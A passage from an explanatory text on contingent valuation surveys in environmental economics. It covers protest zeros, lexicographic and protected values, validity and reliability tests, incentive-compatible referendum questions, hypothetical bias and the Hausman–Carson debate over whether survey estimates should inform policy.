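In the example, 80 percent of people answer, so c is about 0.84 and φ(c)/Φ(c) is about 0.35. If σ is $20 and ρ is 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × $20 × 0.35, or $3.50, and the estimate falls from $37.50 to $34. If ρ is −0.5, protesters tend to value the good more than others do, and the estimate rises to $41.

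*The Effect of Protest Votes on the Estimates of Willingness to Pay* (2001) applies such a model to forest recreation. No protester has named a genuine price, so the data contain no direct evidence about ρ. The estimate of ρ depends on the assumed bell curve and works best if the survey has recorded a factor that makes people protest without affecting how much they value the good. Such a factor is hard to find, since distrust of the government, for example, may affect both.

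Multiple imputation fills in the missing prices instead. The analyst uses the people who answered to predict a range of plausible values for each protester, draws one at random, and calculates the average. Repeating this several times lets the result reflect the uncertainty. If the 20 protesters resemble respondents who would pay $25 on average, the overall mean comes to about $35. This assumes protesters value the good as much as other people with the same recorded characteristics. Rankin and Robinson cite one study in which imputation produced less bias than a selection model. They also cite a review of health surveys that preferred a "double-hurdle" model, which explains the decision to protest separately from the amount a person would pay.

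### Talking people out of a protest

Atkinson and colleagues tried to get protesters to state a price. They wrote half-page appeals asking people to set aside their doubts, and tested these appeals in two British surveys.

One survey asked 746 people about paying higher water bills to make shortages less likely. A quarter (187) protested, but 56 of them agreed to pay something after hearing an appeal to put aside their feelings about water companies and the government. The other survey, about protecting tropical wildlife, had one of two randomly chosen groups read an appeal before answering. The appeal asked them not to worry about corruption and weak institutions in developing countries. Protests were about a third less common in that group.

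True zeros fell by a similar proportion in the wildlife survey, although the appeal was not aimed at people who gave them, so it may have made people more willing to pay in general, as Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge. In the water survey, people who had refused may have taken the second request as a sign that no was the wrong answer. Even a sincere new answer is what the respondent would pay for an imaginary programme run by institutions they trust. The analyst may want to know that amount, but the household would be paying for a different programme.

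### Whether a protest should count

Jorgensen and colleagues object to deleting protesters because many protesters are making a judgment about fairness: they think someone else is responsible, that they already pay enough, or that the government wastes money. Jorgensen and Syme, in *Protest responses and willingness to pay*, suggest that a person's attitude towards paying may be part of the decision to pay. Frey and Pirscher's survey confirms that people who agree to pay can share these objections. Deleting only those who refuse therefore removes the objection only where it was strong enough to change the answer. According to Atkinson and colleagues, Jorgensen and Syme found that deleting protesters would also skew the results towards people who have higher incomes and people who favour paying for environmental goods.

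The reply is that rejecting the bill doesn't reveal how much someone values the good. Rankin and Robinson quote the economist Myrick Freeman, who held that when a person bids zero because they have a right to the good, "the bid is not an indicator of his true valuation". Economists have a particular reason to agree in this case, since their own rules call for asking someone with a right to the good how much compensation they would accept, rather than how much they would pay.

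Freeman's argument shows that a protest zero doesn't mean the respondent places no value on the good. But an analyst who deletes protest zeros and multiplies the new mean by the whole population is giving protesters the average value of everyone else, and the argument doesn't justify that. It also applies only to the value of the outcome. A government planning to pay for a cleaner river with a particular tax needs to know how many people reject that tax, even if all of them want the river cleaned.

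In the Japanese surveys, average WTP alone would not have revealed the growing opposition to the fund. Among people living away from the Seto coast, mean WTP for restoring its natural beauty, calculated without protesters, was almost the same in 2015 as in 1998, but the share protesting rose from 26 to 42 percent. Some of the rise may come from the sample, since internet access in Japan had grown from 13 to 83 percent of people.

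Sun argues in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that people who think a policy may fail are rational to offer less for it, so distrust may be part of their valuation. Someone who would pay $50 for a restored marsh, but sees only an even chance of the money restoring it, might reasonably offer $25. Dropping this person as a protester will make the survey overstate what people would pay for the programme as they expect it to turn out, but keeping the $25 will understate what the marsh is worth to them.

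Many protesters would presumably pay if the terms were different. Many of Frey and Pirscher's respondents wrote that they did not want to buy better treatment for animals one improvement at a time, but would pay for a guarantee that the animals were treated well throughout. It is less clear what terms could satisfy those who chose the statement that animal welfare is a moral question and "cannot be regulated with money". That statement made up 21 percent of the reasons given by protesters who stated a willingness to pay of zero.

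## Refusing to trade nature against money

Some of the people who said that money cannot settle questions of animal welfare may have meant it literally. Such people have what economists call a lexicographic preference, in which no amount of one good makes up for any loss of another. The name comes from the way a lexicon orders words, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

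### A ranking with no exchange rate

Suppose a woman cares about the hectares of forest in her region, h, and about her income, y, and puts the forest first. She prefers the bundle (h₁, y₁) to the bundle (h₂, y₂) if

h₁ > h₂, or if h₁ = h₂ and y₁ > y₂.

A respondent who ranks bundles by forest area, and by money only when the areas are equal, prefers 100 hectares and $60,000 (bundle A) to 100 hectares and $50,000 (bundle B). But if A had even one square millimetre less forest, she would prefer B. This violates the continuity assumption of standard consumer theory, under which someone who prefers A to B must also prefer every bundle close enough to A over B. She never likes two different bundles equally, so no sum of money would leave her exactly as well off after a change in the forest.

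If she has bundle B and a developer wants one hectare, she will refuse any payment for it, so she has no finite willingness to accept (WTA). Her WTP to save the hectare is finite, because she can't give up more than the $50,000 she has.

Edwards, in *Ethical Preferences and the Assessment of Existence Values* (1986), describes a milder version, in which people put whales first only once they have a minimum standard of living. If the woman needs $49,900 to live on, she will pay $100 to save the hectare. Her bid looks ordinary but doesn't measure what the hectare is worth to her, because she would be much better off after paying it. She would also pay $100 whether one hectare or fifty were at risk, so this is another possible cause of scope insensitivity. If her income fell below $49,900, she would pay nothing and sell the whole forest for any price.

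Baron and Leshner (2000) point out in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that even one person who refuses every offer makes the average WTA infinite, and that two people with opposing absolute values would make a decision impossible. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of respondents refuse every offer. But cost-benefit analysis rests on asking whether the winners from a project could compensate the losers, and Hanley, Spash and Walker (1995) argue in *Problems in valuing the benefits of biodiversity protection* that the method loses its justification as more people refuse all compensation.

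Economists have mostly treated lexicographic preferences as a textbook curiosity. Spash, in *Investigating Individual Motives for Environmental Action* (1998), agrees that the strict version must be rare, since it would require people to give up everything for a few more whales. He finds it believable, though, that people have such preferences once they reach a minimum standard of living. That minimum might include a car and a television in a society where people need them to take part. But an analyst who can choose the minimum freely can explain any bid. If the minimum is fixed, the model implies that an extra $1,000 of income will raise the bid by $1,000.

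### Other people who would turn the developer down

A man who wants $5 million for the hectare has ordinary preferences and a very high price. He and the woman would give the same answers to any survey that offered less than $5 million. Another person might sell hectares until only 40 were left and then refuse to sell more, so their survey answer would be either a price or a refusal, depending on how much forest remained.

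Psychologists use the term protected value for a value that its holder says must not be traded for money or other ordinary benefits. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. A lexicographic preference, by contrast, ranks outcomes. Someone who ranks forest above everything else would cut down one hectare to save ten, because that leaves more forest, but someone with a rule against cutting down forests might refuse.

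Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), found that people with protected values were especially reluctant to cause harm, compared with letting it happen. In one such question, opening a dam would save 20 species of fish but wipe out two others downstream. Baron and Leshner add that people with a protected value for forests think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect any forest. These people also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one.

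A taboo trade-off is one that people think it wrong even to consider, such as putting a price on something sacred. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded to such trade-offs with moral outrage and a need to cleanse themselves morally. This outrage doesn't show how a person ranks outcomes, because someone disgusted by an offer may still be willing to accept some amount of money, and someone who refuses every offer may do so calmly.

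### Eagles, turkeys and coyotes

In the spring of 1989, Thomas Stevens and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 1,500 randomly chosen households in New England. Different groups valued bald eagles, wild turkeys, both birds together, the protection of coyotes, or the control of coyotes. Respondents could agree to pay a stated sum between $5 and $150, offer less, or choose a reason for refusing, such as "I refuse to put a dollar value on them". Stevens reports results for 305 responses in a paper in *Benefits and Costs in Natural Resource Planning* (Rettig, 1992). About 32 percent would pay something, 26 percent would not pay because of their finances, 10 percent thought the species worthless, and 32 percent gave protest answers.

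*Measuring the Existence Value of Wildlife* (Stevens, Echeverria and colleagues, 1991) used a set of statements, which Spash reproduces, to look for lexicographic preferences. To count as lexicographic, a respondent had to deny that more money could make up for less wildlife. They also had to agree either that wildlife mattered more than extra money once they had enough to live on, or that extra money would always matter more than wildlife.

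By this test, 70 percent of the sample fitted neither the standard theory nor the lexicographic one, because they rejected money as a measure of wildlife's value but still said what they would pay. Four-fifths of the remaining 30 percent, or about a quarter of the whole sample, counted as lexicographic.

The true share is probably lower than a quarter. Spash observes that people contradict themselves if they say both that money cannot replace wildlife and that money always matters more, and the published figures do not show how many of the quarter did this. Most of the sample gave contradictory answers, so it is also hard to be confident that the rest had thought carefully about the statements.

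### A Highland pinewood

In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, Spash and Hanley (1994) asked 125 students at the University of Stirling directly about rights. A market research company put the same questions to about 200 members of the public in the street.

The interviewers began by asking what the word "biodiversity" suggested. The public's most common answers were "don't know", "haven't a clue" and "nothing". After hearing an official definition, which covered the variety of genes, species and ecosystems in a region, 71 percent of the public and 37 percent of the students said it was totally unfamiliar. When the interviewers described each of these three kinds of variety separately, between 44 and 51 percent of the public did not know whether it was part of biodiversity.

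Respondents then imagined that loggers were about to clear Crannoch Wood, a Highland pine forest with pine martens and capercaillies, and that only a charitable fund could save it. They stated the most they would give in a single payment. Afterwards, about a third said whether wild animals had a right to protection, another third answered the same question about plants and trees, and the rest answered it about ecosystems. Those who answered yes then said whether the right held whatever it cost society.

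Of the 198 members of the public in the final analysis, 197 said yes to the first question about rights and 148 said that the right held at any cost. But 102 of those 148 had just named a sum they would pay. The other 46, or 23 percent of the sample, had offered nothing, and Spash and Hanley classed them as having lexicographic preferences. They left out the 102, whose answers they considered unreliable.

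Lexicographic preferences do not predict a refusal to pay, which is the biggest problem with this classification. Someone who puts the wood first, and has more than the minimum to live on, would give everything they can spare to save it. Spash and Hanley suggest that people offered nothing as a protest against trading a right for money, which is possible. The theory does predict that people will refuse compensation for losing the wood, but the researchers lacked the funding to ask about that.

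The 46 may also have had other reasons. In the whole sample, 31 people said they would not pay because the law should protect biodiversity and "we shouldn't have to pay". This answer could express a belief in an absolute right, but someone might also give it when objecting to a charity appeal for what they consider the government's job. The published counts imply that at least 16 of the 46 gave another reason, such as being unable to afford it.

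The people who did name a sum do not fit the theory well either. The public offered £8 on average, and offers rose by only about 20 pence for each extra £1,000 of household income. If most respondents were giving everything above a fixed minimum, the increase should have been much closer to £1,000. Belief in an absolute right was also barely correlated with the amount people offered (−0.10 to 0.18 across the three groups).

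It seems unlikely that people who had just learned what biodiversity was had already given it absolute priority over money. They may have applied a strong feeling about animals to the new word, as the Norwegians did with fish and coral. In the related study by Hanley and colleagues, people who received more information about biodiversity were willing to pay more to protect it.

Veisten, Navrud and Valen (2006), in *Lexicographic preference in biodiversity valuation*, used data on stated and actual payments to check whether refusers were consistent. Very few respondents both consistently gave biodiversity high priority and were clearly reluctant to trade it for other goods. Those few stated higher amounts than the comparison group and also paid more. Veisten and colleagues conclude that most of them probably just valued biodiversity very highly.

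That seems the most likely explanation, but higher payments can't confirm it, because someone with a lexicographic preference and a minimum income would also pay more than other people. The small number of consistent refusers is stronger evidence, and suggests that the earlier estimates of about a quarter were much too high.

### Arguing with a protected value

Baron and Leshner challenged people's protected values to test how firmly they held them. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest or building a dam that threatened many fish with extinction. In 57 percent of cases, the students said that no benefit could be great enough to make the action acceptable. An interviewer then asked them to think of such a benefit. The students succeeded for about half of these actions, but changed their answer for only about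 a tenth.

In a later controlled experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for counterexamples to half of the values on a list, then answered all the questions again. The share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 percent among those they had reconsidered and stayed at about 46 percent among the others. Most of the protected values therefore remained protected. Thinking about a particular case changed some minds, but it did not lead people to question their other values. Some of the change may also have come from the request itself, which implied that good counterexamples existed.

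In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as killing one in a million of those who ate it or driving wild plants extinct. Some held protected values and said a given harm was unacceptable at any probability. When the benefit was certain, they still approved the wheat in 43 percent of cases if the chance of harm was one in ten million, but in only 7.5 percent if it was one in ten. People without protected values approved it in 86 percent of cases at the lower chance of harm and 34 percent at the higher.

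A person who accepts a small risk of losing a forest in return for some benefit puts a finite price on the forest, at least if they weigh risks consistently. If they accept a probability p of losing it for a benefit worth b, they value it at no more than b/p. For example, someone who accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of losing it for $10 values it at no more than $100 million. Baron and Leshner suggest that researchers could measure trade-offs this way, by asking about small harms and extrapolating to large ones.

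But people may treat a chance of one in ten million as zero, so in a further experiment Baron and Leshner also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125. People with protected values were more willing to accept the harm when there was less of it, and the amount affected them about as much as it affected people without such values. This result is harder to explain by people rounding small chances to zero, and it conflicts with the claim that even one occurrence would be too many.

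Baron and Leshner also made protected values conflict with each other. Participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. In 66 percent of the cases where they had said that both programmes should be safe from cuts, they still did not think it immoral to cut either one. In 23 percent of these cases they said that such choices could always be avoided, compared with 12 percent when neither programme was protected. These answers show that people can set priorities among things they call absolute, but not that they would accept money for them, since someone who would give up a forest to relieve a famine might still refuse to sell it.

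Baron and Leshner overstate how weakly people hold protected values when they call them "strong opinions, weakly held". In the controlled experiment, seven in ten of the values that participants reconsidered stayed protected. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) found that people with strong protected values, who refused to trade, gave the same answers however the researchers framed the choice, while people with few protected values were easily swayed.

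### Citizens and consumers

The philosopher Mark Sagoff offered another explanation in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), arguing that people act in two separate roles. As consumers they pursue what they want for themselves, and as citizens they judge what their community ought to do. Someone might drive to work every day and still vote to close the city centre to cars. On this view, asking what a person would pay for a forest wrongly treats a citizen's judgment as a consumer's want, so it is reasonable to refuse to answer.

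The referendum format partly answers this objection, because it asks people to vote on a policy and a tax, as citizens do. But the analyst then converts the votes into a value per household and adds it to the values of ordinary purchases. A respondent who voted for what seemed right for the country could fairly complain that the analyst has treated the vote as a bid.

Spash, who shares Sagoff's concern for ethics, thinks people can't separate their roles as consumers and citizens. People who boycotted South African oranges under apartheid were shopping and taking a political stand at the same time. The boundary between markets and politics also moves, since societies turn common land into private property and sometimes turn it back. Current practice therefore can't settle what people should buy and sell.

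People acting as citizens also face trade-offs, because a government that protects a forest has to give up something else. In the volume that Rettig compiled, Alan Randall proposes that governments keep to a safe minimum standard of conservation unless the cost is "intolerably high". This would let voters give nature priority without making that priority absolute. Someone would still have to decide which costs are intolerable, and that decision would cap what the country would pay.

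### What a refusal may mean

A person who refuses to put a price on a wood may think it has a right to exist that no payment can override. They may instead accept that protecting it has to compete with other goals but object to acting as its buyer. Or they may not have thought about what refusing would involve. Some evidence supports each explanation.

Spash found signs of a belief in rights in a survey about the effects of climate change in the year 2100. Respondents said whether people today should compensate future generations for damage, and whether their answer would change if those generations were richer or poorer. For sea level rise, 17 percent of those who thought compensation was due regardless of wealth left the payment question blank, compared with 3 percent of those whose answer depended on wealth. The first group was also less likely to offer zero (24 percent compared with 32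 percent). If this pattern is general, researchers are more likely to find believers in rights among people who leave the payment question blank than among those who offer nothing.

The 31 people who wanted the law to protect Crannoch Wood may have been objecting to the role of buyer. The counterexamples in Baron and Leshner's controlled experiment also suggest that many people object mainly to exchanging unlike things. Where people had started with a protected value, 20 of their counterexamples traded like for like, such as some species for more species, and only 9 traded one kind of good for another. However, they had just answered questions about like-for-like trades, which may have given them the idea. Also in Rettig's volume, James Opaluch and Thomas Grigalunas propose that surveys about oil spills ask how much restoration of nature would make up for the damage. Someone who objects only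 to trading nature for money could answer that question.

Some of Baron and Leshner's participants seem not to have thought the case through, since they changed their answers as soon as they considered an example. Stevens attributes many of the New England protests to ambivalence, the difficulty of comparing two things that both matter. Ambivalent people should easily accept a large gain in wildlife for a small payment but struggle with intermediate amounts. According to Spash, Stevens and colleagues later found some evidence of this for sums between $50 and $75.

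A survey could distinguish the explanations better by asking refusers to vote on a law to protect the wood at several costs to the public. Someone who believes in an absolute right should vote yes at every cost. Someone who only dislikes being a buyer should vote yes at low costs and no at high enough ones. People who had not thought about the question should be the most likely to change their votes after looking for counterexamples. Spash and Hanley asked a similar question, whether the right held whatever it cost society, but they named no cost, so respondents could say yes without considering what anyone would have to give up.

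## Judging answers when no true value is known

A respondent who names a price without protest may still name the wrong one. Economists cannot look up what a pinewood is worth to a household, so they have to judge surveys indirectly. A survey is valid if it measures the intended value without systematic error, and reliable if repeating it gives similar results.

### Validity and reliability

Content validity depends on whether the questionnaire describes the right good in a way that people understand and believe. Researchers assess it by reading the questionnaire closely and trying it out. The OECD handbook describes how Mourato and Smith surveyed 214 farmers in the Peruvian Amazon to find out what yearly payment would persuade a farmer to stop clearing and burning a hectare of forest and grow crops among trees instead. In the pilots they offered farmers different payments, and the farmers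 compared offers and became discontented. Statistical tests on the answers might never have revealed this problem. For the main survey the researchers let each farmer name a sum, used drawings because most of the farmers could not read, and pointed out that a high bid might lose to cheaper suppliers.

Construct validity depends on whether the answers relate to other things as they should. One branch of it, theoretical validity, compares the answers with the predictions of economics, using tests of scope and income. Surveys usually find that richer people will pay more, but that WTP rises by a smaller percentage than income. Critics saw this as a failure because they considered the environment a luxury, on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer. Flores and Carson replied that this definition of a luxury applies to goods whose quantity people can choose. When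 the quantity is fixed, WTP can rise more slowly than income even for a luxury. As with scope, the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

The gap between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) is another apparent failure. In 45 studies reviewed by Horowitz and McConnell, WTA averaged seven times WTP. The ratio was about ten for public goods and three for ordinary private ones. The ratio was no smaller in studies that used real goods, so hypothetical questions can't be the main cause of the gap.

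Convergent validity, the other branch, is agreement with a different method of valuing the same thing. The Peruvian farmers wanted an average of $138 to convert a hectare, and the average difference in returns over the first two years was $144 in experimental data. In *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies*, Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996) collected 83 studies that had valued a good both by survey and from behaviour, which allowed 616 comparisons. For example, economists can infer the value of a lake from how far anglers travel to it, or the value of clean air from house prices. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the value inferred from behaviour (95 percent interval 0.81 to 0.96), and the median ratio was 0.75.

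This is good evidence against the suspicion that people always exaggerate in surveys, but weaker evidence that any particular figure is right. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available*, reports a correlation of 0.78 between survey values and values inferred from behaviour. When goods differ greatly in value, a correlation of that size is compatible with large errors in the value of each good. The inferred values also rest on assumptions, such as what an hour of travel costs the traveller. Carson adds that published comparisons tend to show either close agreement or a very large gap, which suggests that economists on both sides can pick the results they expected.

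Nobody can check survey answers about passive-use value against behaviour, because this kind of value leaves no behaviour to observe. The 616 comparisons, in which surveys passed this test, therefore cover goods that people use, and these are the goods for which governments need surveys least. People who use a good, such as a lake they fish, also usually know it well before they are interviewed.

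Criterion validity is agreement with what people actually pay or how they actually vote, which is the closest thing to a right answer. Most tests of it use private goods in a laboratory, but a few American surveys asked about a measure in nearly the same words as a real ballot. According to Carson, these surveys predicted the votes well, and underestimated support when analysts counted "don't know" as a no. The ballots often involved some passive-use value, so they are among the most relevant evidence. But a ballot measure has only one cost, so the vote tests willingness to pay only at that amount. In the Alaska survey, two-fifths of the lower-bound mean came from households that would supposedly pay more than $250, and a real vote at $30 could not have shown whether they would.

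Reliability is easier to test. McConnell and colleagues reviewed studies that questioned the same people twice and found that their two values generally correlated at between 0.5 and 0.9. When Carson's team gave the Alaska questionnaire to a new sample two years later, the equations predicting WTP were almost identical. People are clearly not answering at random, but reliable answers can still be biased. The attitude theory of Kahneman and colleagues also predicts stable answers, since someone who is upset about oiled birds this year will probably be just as upset in two years, however many birds the question mentions.

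### Why a tax vote rewards honesty and a donation question does not

Many economists distrusted surveys because they expected people to lie. Paul Samuelson predicted in 1954 that people would pretend to care less about public goods than they did, hoping that others would pay. In a paper for the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), Carson, Theodore Groves and Mark Machina worked out when lying would help a respondent. Carson and Groves published a later version in 2007.

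Their argument starts from whether a question is consequential, meaning that the respondent thinks the answer might influence a decision and cares what the decision is. If either condition fails, every possible answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory gives no basis for predicting what they will say, or even that they will be honest.

Suppose a household values a programme at v dollars and would have to pay a tax of c dollars if the programme went ahead. A yes vote raises the chance of that by some small amount d. The household's expected gain from voting yes instead of no is

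d × (v − c).

This is positive if the programme is worth more than the tax and negative if it is worth less, so the household does best by voting honestly. Economists call a question with this property incentive compatible. An advisory referendum can also have this property, because the government is still more likely to act if more people vote yes, so d is smaller but above zero. The same is true if the government asks a random sample instead of the whole electorate. Any d above zero gives the same best answer, because d only multiplies the result.

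Now suppose a charity asks whether the household would give $50 to restore a marsh that is worth $20 to it. A yes makes the charity more likely to launch an appeal, again by an amount d. The household does not have to give anything once the appeal begins, and there is some chance, q, that other people's gifts will pay for the marsh. Even if it gives nothing, its expected gain from having said yes is

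d × q × v,

which is positive whatever sum the charity mentioned. The household should therefore say yes to $50, then wait for others to pay. The size of the marsh doesn't affect the best answer either, as long as the household wants it at all, so a donation question can produce insensitivity to scope among perfectly rational people. Questions about new consumer products have a similar flaw, because a yes encourages the company to make the product and the customer can decide later whether to buy it.

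An experiment in Boulder County, Colorado, partly confirms this. Champ and colleagues asked people about paying for public open space through either a tax that would follow a referendum or a voluntary contribution to a fund. Stated WTP was significantly lower for the tax, as the theory predicts. The results gave much less support to their two predictions about a third version, in which the fund would return the money if the project did not go ahead.

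The argument for honesty also requires that the government can compel payment and that the vote does not affect what it offers later. A voter who expects the school board to propose a cheaper bond if this one fails may vote against a bond that is worth its cost. Respondents must believe the stated price too. Carson, Groves and Machina expect people who hear an implausible price to substitute their own guess and vote on that.

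Consequentiality gives people a reason to report v honestly, but it does not help them work out what v is. Someone who learned about cold-water coral half an hour ago can vote sincerely on a value that a different talk would have changed. The theory therefore addresses the objection that respondents lie, but leaves open whether they have a settled value to report.

### Stated and real payments

Hypothetical bias is the usual name for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Foster and colleagues reviewed laboratory and field studies in 1997 and found that stated amounts were mostly between 1.3 and 14 times the real ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) included only studies that used the same procedure for stated and real payments, which left 28 studies and 83 comparisons. Carson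 gives the median ratio in the published version as 1.35 and notes that a few huge ratios pull the mean much higher. Stated amounts in these experiments were therefore typically about a third higher than real ones, whereas people commonly assume they are two or three times as high.

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, consider even this figure irrelevant. In most such experiments, one group pays real money and the other is told that its answers will have no effect. That makes the second group's question inconsequential, unlike a government survey about a tax. Comparisons with donations exaggerate the survey's error if people overstate their gifts in the survey and then free-ride by letting others pay, because the stated amount is then too high and the real one too low. Foster and colleagues compared surveys with a real appeal for an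 endangered bird and thought that free-riding might explain as much of the gap as the hypothetical question did.

Carson and Groves are right that the laboratory result can't simply be applied to a tax survey. But a survey is consequential only to people who believe it is, and many don't. In the wetland surveys that Hwang and Petrolia studied, people who doubted that their answers mattered were more likely to opt out. Others with the same doubt presumably voted anyway, much like the laboratory group whose answers had no effect. Carson, Groves and List tested the theory in an experiment with a yes-or-no vote, and Whitehead and colleagues cite the result in support of it. Experimenters can make votes count, but their results can't show how many respondents in an ordinary survey believe their answers matter.

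The OECD expects the bias to be worst for distant, complex and unfamiliar goods, because people may not be able to form a preference during one short survey. Real payments are also hardest to arrange for these goods, because a researcher can't, for example, tax a randomly chosen half of the population to protect a reef.

### Repairs

Practitioners have tried many ways to improve the answers. The NOAA panel's reminders about budgets and substitutes are the most common, but the studies that Kahneman and colleagues cite suggest that reminders of substitutes do little. Giving people time has had a clearer effect. Whittington and colleagues found in 1992 that respondents given 24 hours to think at home offered significantly less, which suggests that people's answers are not yet settled at the end of an interview.

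A more direct approach, called "cheap talk", is to tell respondents about hypothetical bias and ask them to answer as if the payment were real. When Cummings and Taylor introduced it in 1999, it brought stated payments close to real ones. Later studies found that it usually reduced the gap without closing it, and short scripts seem to work less well than long ones. Other researchers ask respondents to promise to answer honestly, which lowered willingness to pay in a study of sushi made with insects and in another about two British cultural institutions.

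Lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Carson and Groves object that respondents who hear that other people say yes and then don't pay may conclude that the good is disappointing or that many households will dodge the tax. Either belief would lower their offers for a reason unrelated to honesty. Anyone who already thinks survey values are too high will tend to count whatever lowers them as a success. Carson and Groves have fewer objections to a milder script that only asks people to make sure they could afford the payment.

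Certainty questions are better supported, because researchers have compared the answers with real payments. Champ and Bishop asked people how sure they were that they would pay the stated amount, and those who were surer were more likely to agree when the request was real. Analysts can therefore treat unsure yeses as noes. Alberini and colleagues applied a similar question to scope. They asked separate groups in Canada and the United States what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying over ten years by 1 in 1,000 or by 5 in 1,000, using grids of coloured squares to show the risks. If value is proportional to the risk reduction, people should be willing to pay about five times as much for the larger one.

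| Median WTP | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, more confident | $126 | $414 | 3.3 |
| Canada, less confident | $136 | $268 | 2.0 |
| US, more confident | $23 | $205 | 8.9 |
| US, less confident | $236 | $445 | 1.9 |

The ratios for confident respondents did not differ significantly from five, while those for the others were too low. About 12 percent of respondents had failed a simple test of whether they understood the grids, but excluding people who failed such tests did not make the answers proportional. Confidence therefore seems to capture something that a comprehension test does not. However, the estimates must be imprecise if ratios as far apart as 3.3 and 8.9 are both compatible with five. The choice of which respondents to keep also greatly affects the estimated values, since confident Americans would pay a tenth as much as the others for the smaller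 reduction.

Repeated questions let people practise a task they have never done before. McFadden argued for them in the book that BP funded. Whitehead, who criticises most of that book, agrees with him on this and gave up the single question in 2017. But repetition weakens the incentive to be honest. A respondent who sees the price change between questions learns that it is negotiable, and answers to a first and second price often don't fit any single underlying value. Practice also doesn't guarantee attention. Many participants in the coral workshops seem to have ignored the cost despite completing twelve cards each. In a survey about a seabird sanctuary, Whitehead estimated a 36 percent chance that a person had ignored the cost, and allowing for this halved the estimated WTP.

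In the best-known recent guidance, Johnston and colleagues (2017) recommend a single yes-or-no question because it gives respondents an incentive to answer honestly and has done well in tests of validity. However, each answer reveals less about the respondent's value than some other formats would. Carson and Groves, whose theory supports the format, warn that it needs large samples and careful pretesting, and that researchers may sometimes reasonably prefer a more informative question.

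### Some number or no number

Diamond and Hausman (1994) asked in their title whether "some number" is better than "no number". They argued that without market outcomes for comparison, surveys have to pass tests of internal consistency, especially the adding-up test. In their view, surveys had failed these tests, and current methods were unsuitable for assessing damages or for cost-benefit analysis.

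Hausman was once only dubious about contingent valuation, while Diamond thought it hopeless, but by 2012 Hausman agreed with Diamond. In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, Hausman (2012) names three problems that two decades of research had not solved: exaggerated answers, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and embedding, which for Hausman includes insensitivity to scope. Hausman thinks embedding is the hardest to fix because respondents are "inventing their answers on the fly". Hausman also complains that defenders dismiss every study that fails as a bad study, then praise the next one until it fails too. Unless researchers solve these problems, Hausman would give such surveys "zero weight" in public decisions. If studies routinely passed adding-up tests, Hausman would be willing to reconsider whether there has been progress, but would not consider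 that enough to give the surveys weight.

The complaint about defenders is fair, because Carson blamed most failed scope tests on poor design, and a defence that can explain away every failure predicts little. But some of these excuses can be tested. Carson had argued that people in the bird study ignored the number of birds because all three versions described a tiny share of the population. Hanemann later repeated the survey in a shopping mall, telling one group that 1 percent of the birds were affected and another that 10 percent were, and found a sizeable and statistically significant difference in WTP.

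Carson also replies that people are just as inconsistent when they buy pizza. He adds that leaving passive-use value out of a cost-benefit analysis in effect sets it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao (2012), in *From Exxon to BP*, propose judging the method against explicit criteria of validity, using evidence from both standard and behavioural economics. Lusk (2012), in *How reliable are surveys of public opinion and preference*, describes their article, like Carson's, as generally favourable to the method. In a further reply, *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013), Haab and colleagues argue that dismissing the method is unwarranted, but do not claim that it has won the argument.

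Whether a doubtful estimate is better than none depends on the decision. Suppose a survey puts the value of a programme at $150 per household. Dividing that by 14, the top of Foster's range, still leaves more than $10, so the estimate is useful if the programme costs $10 per household, because the programme would pass even on a very pessimistic view of hypothetical bias. If it costs $100 per household, the estimate is nearly useless, because the programme would pass only if people overstated its value by less than 50%.

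This reasoning assumes that people valued the programme in question. If they would also have offered $150 for one a tenth as large, dividing their answers by a factor doesn't help, and the government can't use the survey to decide how large the programme should be. Hausman is therefore right that insensitivity to scope is a more serious objection than exaggeration. But it applies only to surveys that fail a scope test or that nobody has tested, so it isn't a good reason to ignore a survey whose answers vary strongly with scope.

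### Letting experts or legislatures decide

Hausman would instead leave such decisions to experts and elected politicians. After an oil spill, trustees appointed through the government or the courts can work out how much it would cost to restore the environment. They often use habitat equivalency analysis, which measures how much new habitat would make up for the habitat lost. For other decisions, Diamond and Hausman point out that Congress decides either way, and the only question is whether it should have survey results when it does.

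Habitat equivalency avoids asking anyone about money, and Carson accepts it for small injuries where the new habitat is nearby and of the same kind. But it doesn't measure what the public lost. Taken to an extreme, it would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and restore prairie in Nebraska instead. Ecologists can estimate how many ducks each would support, but they have no special knowledge of how much people care about the difference. Restoration cost doesn't measure value either, since repairing a marsh may cost far more or far less than people would pay for it.

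A legislature has a better claim to decide. Its members can hear evidence for weeks, compare a reef with a hospital, and lose their seats if voters dislike the result. They can also take account of harm without putting a price on it, so Carson's point that harm without a number gets counted as zero applies more to a cost-benefit table than to a vote in Congress. But most legislators know no more about cold-water coral than their constituents do, and they too must rely on what others tell them, including lobbyists. A random sample of the public at least provides information from a source that no interested party selected.

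Ascher and Steelman (2006), in *Valuation in the environmental policy process*, ask whether "expert valuation", meaning any process in which experts determine how much people value parts of an ecosystem, will replace democratic expression. The concern applies to surveys as well as to Hausman's trustees, because an economist who turns votes into dollars also stands between the public and the government. That is a reason to give legislators the survey's questions and the raw share of yes votes along with the dollar figure. A member of Congress can understand that 52 percent of people would pay $30 without having to trust the curve an economist fitted to the votes.
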